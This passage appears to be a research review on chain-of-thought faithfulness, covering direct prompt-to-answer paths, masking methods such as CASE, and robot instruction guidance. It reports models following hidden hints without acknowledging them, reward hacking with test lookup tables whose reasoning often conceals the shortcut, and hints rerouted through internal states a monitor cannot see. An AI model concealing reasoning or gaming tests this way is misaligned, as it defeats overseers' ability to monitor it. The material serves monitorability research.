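Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Someone who monitors a model by reading this text needs the answer to depend on it. But the prompt can also affect the answer directly, as in the arithmetic experiments with one written step. For example, a misleading hint in the prompt may change the answer to match it, while the reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint.

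Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, measure the direct path in two ways. In the first, they alter the model's attention, the mechanism by which it reads earlier text, so that the answer can read the reasoning but not the prompt. They then compare the answer's probabilities with those from an ordinary run:

KL-DE = KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero if they are the same. Since C keeps its real value in both runs, the comparison corresponds to the total direct effect, which includes the interaction.

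The second measure, Grad-DE, uses gradients to calculate how strongly a tiny change in the representation of each piece of text would alter the loss on the answer, then reports the prompt's share of the total. It is more stable than KL-DE when the model is almost certain of its answer, as models often are after reinforcement learning. But a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a hint could change the answer completely even if altering it slightly has almost no effect.

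Jia and colleagues tested their measures on difficult science questions for which a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four AI judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. The gradient measures ranked the two models in the expected order, while a KL-based measure of reliance on the reasoning ranked them in the reverse order. This is weak evidence because two models give only one comparison, which a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of getting right.

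### Weakening the direct path in training

In the reinforcement learning used here, a model writes several responses to each prompt, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Jia and colleagues left the responses and scores alone and changed only the update:

| Method | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | Hides the prompt from the answer while computing the loss |
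| Gradient mask | Computes the loss as usual, but sends no gradient through the links from answer to prompt |
| CoT Gradient | Adjusts the model's weights using only the positions of the reasoning text |
| FACT | Distorts the prompt's internal representation in a direction chosen to raise the loss |

They first trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on arithmetic problems with a hint of the form "A Stanford professor guessed …", which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but rarely mentioned them. All four methods made the hinted number appear more often in the reasoning. But because most hints were right, the hinted number could also appear in reasoning that solved the problem without using the hint.

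A better test changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared how far each change shifted the answer. During ordinary training, the copy in the prompt came to matter more. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the copy in the reasoning mattered about as much as the one in the prompt, or more.

The second task was to repair faulty programs, with a reward for passing a set of visible tests. Under every method, models learned to write a lookup table that returned the expected results. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the pass rate approached 100% on the visible tests and levelled off at about 32% on hidden ones. After ordinary training or the gradient mask, the reasoning almost never revealed the table, but after the other three methods it often contained the table. The measured direct effect fell under these three methods, but the shortcut had only moved to the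 path through the reasoning, where a monitor could see it. A small direct effect therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

In the third experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 problems. Models trained with CoT Gradient followed the hints about as often as those with ordinary training. When they followed a hint, their reasoning contained the hinted value about 90% of the time. This count, too, makes the method look better than it is, because a model that follows a hint answers with the hinted value, so any reasoning that states the answer will contain that value. Explicit acknowledgement of the hint is a more informative measure, and it stayed stable with CoT Gradient but declined with ordinary training.

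### Hiding the question at answer time

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the mask in place when the model is in use, so the model can read the question while it reasons but cannot see it when it answers. In multiple-choice tasks, the answer options stay visible. The model is trained on four kinds of example. The first has an ordinary question, reasoning and answer. The second pairs the question with reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, and trains the model to give that wrong answer. The third adds a misleading hint to the question but keeps the correct reasoning and answer. The fourth removes the question.

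The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. One test replaces the reasoning with dots, and the other keeps the reasoning but swaps in a different question. A model that relies on its reasoning should change its answer often in the first test and rarely in the second.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a new question |
|---|---|---|---|
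| Untreated | 92.2% | 4.2% | 35.8% |
| Training alone | 94.6% | 7.8% | 23.0% |
| Mask alone | 93.4% | 61.0% | 1.8% |
| Training and mask | 94.4% | 63.6% | 0.2% |

The mask accounts for most of the change, and it nearly guarantees the result when dots replace the reasoning. The model then has to answer without access to the question or any reasoning, so it must guess among the options. With four options, a random guess would differ from the original answer 75% of the time. Wang and colleagues report that CASE beats the strongest earlier method by an average of 37% on a combined score, but that score includes this test and a similar one that cuts the reasoning short.

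The test with a new question is more useful, because the mask does not block every path. The model could read the question while reasoning, so the internal states of the reasoning text may still contain information about it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. On ARC-Easy, a new question changed only 0.2% of answers, which suggests that little of this information affects the answer when the reasoning already indicates one.

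Results differed on StrategyQA's true-or-false questions. CASE increased the share of answers that changed with the question from 38.2% to 48.0% for Llama and from 19.8% to 36.6% for Qwen3-8B, but reduced it from 22.4% to 17.8% for a distilled DeepSeek model. Wang and colleagues had masked only 80% of the question text so that the model could still identify the statement to judge. When they masked all of it for Llama, a changed question could affect the answer only through the states of the reasoning text, and the share rose to 65.0%, compared with 22.6% without a mask. Random sampling may explain part of the 65.0%, but if the model had been choosing between "true" and "false" at random, at most half of its answers would have changed. Some responses may also have contained no valid answer.

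### How task difficulty changes the role of reasoning

The direct path isn't always a fault. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much models depend on single steps of their reasoning. They took problems a model had solved correctly, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They counted the error as propagated if the final answer was wrong.

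| Model | Grade-school maths | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors propagated more often on tasks where the model was less accurate to begin with. Within the general-knowledge test, which has the same format throughout, Gemma's propagation rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for "global facts". The DeepSeek model, distilled from a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, was less affected by errors, and its rates didn't follow the same order across tasks.

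The kinds of error differed between the tasks, so Jia and Mu also compared matched errors. Wrong numbers propagated in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. False statements in words propagated in 6.5% and 18.6% of cases on the same tasks. Using a statistical model of all the results, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error. The matched comparison suggests that the type of error matters more than this, since it made a difference of 46 points on the harder arithmetic task.

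The exact rate for hard reasoning is also uncertain. Two people who labelled a random sample found propagation in 24% of the hard-reasoning cases, compared with 44% by the paper's own labels. The order of the three tasks stayed the same, with 15% for general knowledge and none for grade-school maths.

A model that recovers from an error may be relying on the correct steps before the error and the new ones it writes afterward, rather than answering straight from the prompt. But it can also consult the question, which probably helps on easy problems. CASE gives up some of this protection because it hides the question when the model answers, and its second kind of training example rewards the model for following reasoning to a wrong conclusion. This makes the reasoning a better guide to the answer, but it could also make errors in the reasoning more harmful. By contrast, the small transformers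 trained on corrupted sums learned to skip a written step when it was unreliable.

### Robots that act from the scene alone

Similar problems arise in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) trained one such model without any instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) tested normally trained models without instructions. Both used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups. The table gives the share of tasks the robot completed.

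| Model and instructions | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model based on Qwen3-VL, trained with instructions | 97.8% | 98.8% | 92.0% | 97.4% |
| Same design, trained without | 90.2% | 99.6% | 86.0% | 9.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, tested with instructions | 97.6% | 98.4% | 94.5% | 97.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, tested without | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5, tested with instructions | 98.8% | 98.2% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
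| π0.5, tested without | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% |

In the first three groups, each scene appears with only one task, so a model can learn what to do from the picture. In the Goal group, several tasks share a scene, and success without instructions falls to about 10%. Lian and colleagues also trained on real-world recordings and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the recordings. The version without instructions almost never succeeded there, while the ordinary version succeeded 55.2% of the time.

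A model that scores high without an instruction may still follow instructions when it has them, because doing the only task ever shown in a scene is a reasonable guess when no task is specified. Fang and colleagues therefore built LIBERO-CF, which pairs the familiar scenes with instructions for a different task that is also possible there. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of attempts and the original one in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% and the original one in 78.6%. Removing the original task's object from one group of scenes raised the average success of three models on the new tasks from 20.0% to 40.0%, so the familiar object caused some of the failures.

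### Guidance from the whole instruction

To strengthen the instruction's influence, Fang and colleagues run a model with and without it and combine the two predicted movements:

guided movement = a₀ + ω · (a₁ − a₀)

Here a₁ is the movement with the instruction, a₀ is the movement without it, and ω is the guidance strength. With ω = 1 + α, this is the contrastive decoding formula applied to movements instead of word scores. The difference in brackets is the total effect of the instruction when the picture stays the same.

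Correcting word scores only requires putting the right word first, but a corrected movement also has to be the right size. Suppose a robot's hand would move 10 cm to the left without an instruction and 2 cm to the right with it. At ω = 1.5, the value used for π0.5, the hand moves 8 cm to the right. That helps if the requested object is far to the right, but the hand overshoots if the object is only 2 cm away. Fang and colleagues found that too much guidance makes handling less accurate.

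They tried two references, the same model with the instruction removed and a separate model trained on pictures alone. These are averages over LIBERO-CF:

| Model | Reference | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | No guidance | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Instruction removed | 5.8% | 0.9% | 76.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Separate model | 11.3% | 2.1% | 41.0% |
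| π0.5 | No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0.5 | Instruction removed | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| π0.5 | Separate model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

Guidance stopped the old behaviour more often than it produced the new one. With the separate model as the reference, OpenVLA-OFT's success on the original task fell by 38 points, but its success on the requested task rose by less than two. The robot test is harder to pass by accident than VQA-CP, where a method could gain accuracy just by avoiding the usual answer. A robot that avoids its usual movement still has to find and grasp the right object. On a real robot arm, with ten trials per instruction, guidance from the separate model raised π0.5's success by an average of 17.2 points.

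Lian and colleagues train with a related contrast. Their loss rewards the model when its internal representation of the action makes the instruction easier to predict than it is from the picture alone. As with the captioning losses, this difference could also grow if the prediction from the picture alone got worse, so they block the gradient through that term. Success in SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%.

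### Two paths within one instruction

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, argue that comparing runs with and without the whole instruction mixes two effects. An instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup" can help the model find the soup in the picture, and it can also retrieve a memorised movement towards where the soup stood in training. When the soup is in its usual place, both effects move the hand to the same spot.

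To separate them, the researchers swapped the requested object with another. Five of six models then closed the gripper at the object's old place in 796 of 800 trials. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200. In another test, the researchers left the scene unchanged and named a different object in the instruction. Three models went to the place of the scene's original task, which is the scene shortcut described above. The other three, including π0.5, responded to the instruction, but usually by going to the place where the newly named object had stood in training.

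In π0.5, the image and the instruction can read each other, and the part that produces movements reads both. Zhang and colleagues blocked two sets of links separately. The grounding cut stops the image representation from reading the instruction. The direct cut stops the movement part from reading the instruction, although it can still read an image representation that has done so. They ran 200 trials per condition with moved objects:

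| Links blocked | Closed on moved object | Closed at old place | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

(The first column leaves out successes in two of the five tasks, where the object had moved to a place that the model associated with other tasks. This is why more trials ended in success than the column suggests.)

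With the grounding links cut, the robot never reached the moved object by this count, so the model had been using its visual input. Cutting the direct links instead made the robot reach the object more than twice as often, so those links had been steering the hand toward the object's old position.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the two paths different instructions, which creates the mixed state that defines a natural direct effect. When the image representation and the movement part both received the instruction about the soup, the hand went to the soup's old place in 29 of 50 trials. This fell to 9 when the movement part received an instruction about another object, or no instruction. When the requested object was orange juice, giving the movement part an instruction about a second object sent the hand to that object's training place in 16 of 50 trials, compared with none under the original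 instruction. These swaps are stronger evidence than the cuts alone because they show what information the direct path carries.

### Separate guidance for each path

Their correction, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), measures each path's effect by cutting it and subtracting. If v is the model's predicted direction and speed of movement, then

v_g = v − v(grounding links cut)

v_d = v − v(direct links cut)

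guided movement = v + a · v_g − b · v_d

If we treat the image as the mediator of the instruction, v_g corresponds to the total indirect effect and v_d to the total direct effect. The match is approximate because the grounding cut in this formula covers only object names and the main camera.

Suppose the direct path pulls the hand 3 cm left towards the old place, and the grounding path pulls it 2 cm right towards the object. Without an instruction, the hand would stay still. If the two effects add, the hand moves 1 cm left. Guidance from the whole instruction at ω = 1.5 moves it 1.5 cm left, further from the object. With a and b both 1, PSG removes the pull to the left and doubles the pull to the right, so the hand moves 4 cm right.

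The researchers set a to 5 and b to 1. They compared PSG on π0.5 with the whole-instruction guidance of Fang and colleagues, without the separately trained model:

| Method | Original tasks completed | Moved groceries reached | Moved groceries, task completed | All moved objects reached | All moved objects, task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.7% | 22.0% | 16.6% | 62.6% | 31.7% |
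| Whole instruction | 87.7% | 26.6% | 16.4% | 61.1% | 29.6% |
| PSG | 95.2% | 52.6% | 40.8% | 76.5% | 44.7% |

As in the example, whole-instruction guidance made the robot reach the soup less often, in 5 of 50 trials instead of 21. Some of the trials in the table were also used to choose a and b. On grocery trials that shared no task or starting position with the trials used for that choice, PSG raised the success rate from 13.9% to 28.2%, a smaller gain in percentage points but still a doubling. Each half of the correction helped by itself. In a separate set of 200 trials, the robot completed 33 tasks without guidance, 52 with only the grounding effect amplified, 58 with only the direct effect removed, and 84 with both.

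The gains were uneven. For four of the ten groceries, PSG reached the moved object at most once in 50 trials. One of these was the barbecue sauce, whose name did not direct the model's attention to the right part of the picture, so PSG had little grounding to amplify. On π0, an older model with the same weakness, PSG reached 6 moved objects in 500 trials and completed no tasks. On LIBERO-CF, where the instruction changes and the objects stay in place, PSG completed 18.2% of tasks, compared with 17.9% for whole-instruction guidance, so its advantage in task success was mostly limited to moved objects.

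Reaching the object also isn't enough to complete the task. For objects moved by more than 30 cm, the researchers replaced the model's own grounding effect with a push in the true direction. The robot then reached 81% of the objects, compared with 50% with PSG, but completed only 18% of the tasks.

### Cuts compared with subtraction

Comparing the final outputs of two runs shows only the net effect of everything that differs between them. In the hand example, the instruction's net effect is 1 cm to the left, which does not reveal the two opposing pulls. Similarly, a single output comparison for π0.5 would have shown that the instruction affected the movement, but not that one path led to the object and the other away from it.

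Cutting the direct links also allows a check that output subtraction does not. After cutting them, Zhang and colleagues replaced the instruction's stored values with other numbers. The predicted movement stayed exactly the same, so no other connection was carrying that information to the movement part. In visual contrastive decoding, by contrast, the noised picture still contained much information about which objects were present.

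The measured effect of cutting a path still depends on the reference state used for comparison. In the orange juice task, when the instruction was blocked from both paths, the robot's hand went to the second object's training location in 30 of 50 trials. The robot therefore has default behavior even without an instruction, and any comparison with that state includes this behavior.

The two paths also don't separate perceiving from remembering as neatly as their names suggest. In π0.5, the instruction tokens can attend to the image, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found information about the target's location in the text representation too. Cutting the direct path would remove that information along with the memorised movement, so the benefit of the cut is net of any useful grounding the direct path may carry.

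### When information takes another route

A path can matter even if cutting it changes nothing in familiar scenes. With objects in their usual places, π0.5 reached them in 249 of 250 trials without the direct links and in 213 without the grounding links. Either path was usually enough, so testing only these scenes could make both seem less important than they are. Their separate roles became visible only when the objects moved.

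Networks can also compensate within a single run. *The Hydra Effect* reports that when one attention layer of a language model is switched off, a later layer partly makes up for it. The change in output then understates what the missing layer normally contributes. Conversely, a cut can cause new behaviour. In π0, the grounding cut sent the hand to a different object's training place in 72 of 200 trials, although the hand had never gone there before the cut.

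Training under a mask gives a network more opportunity to reroute information, because the weights can change over thousands of updates and the loss rewards any route that leads to the right output. If the mask hides a hint in the prompt from the answer, the reasoning can repeat the hint in words, where a monitor may notice it, or its internal states can carry the hint invisibly. Wang and colleagues' test for CASE can detect the second route. It substitutes a new question but keeps the words of the reasoning the same, so where the mask covers the whole question, a changed answer points to the internal states. Jia and colleagues also changed the hint in the prompt while keeping the reasoning, but their masks apply only during training updates, so the new hint could also affect the answer directly. Repeating their test with the prompt hidden from the answer would show how much the internal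 states carry.
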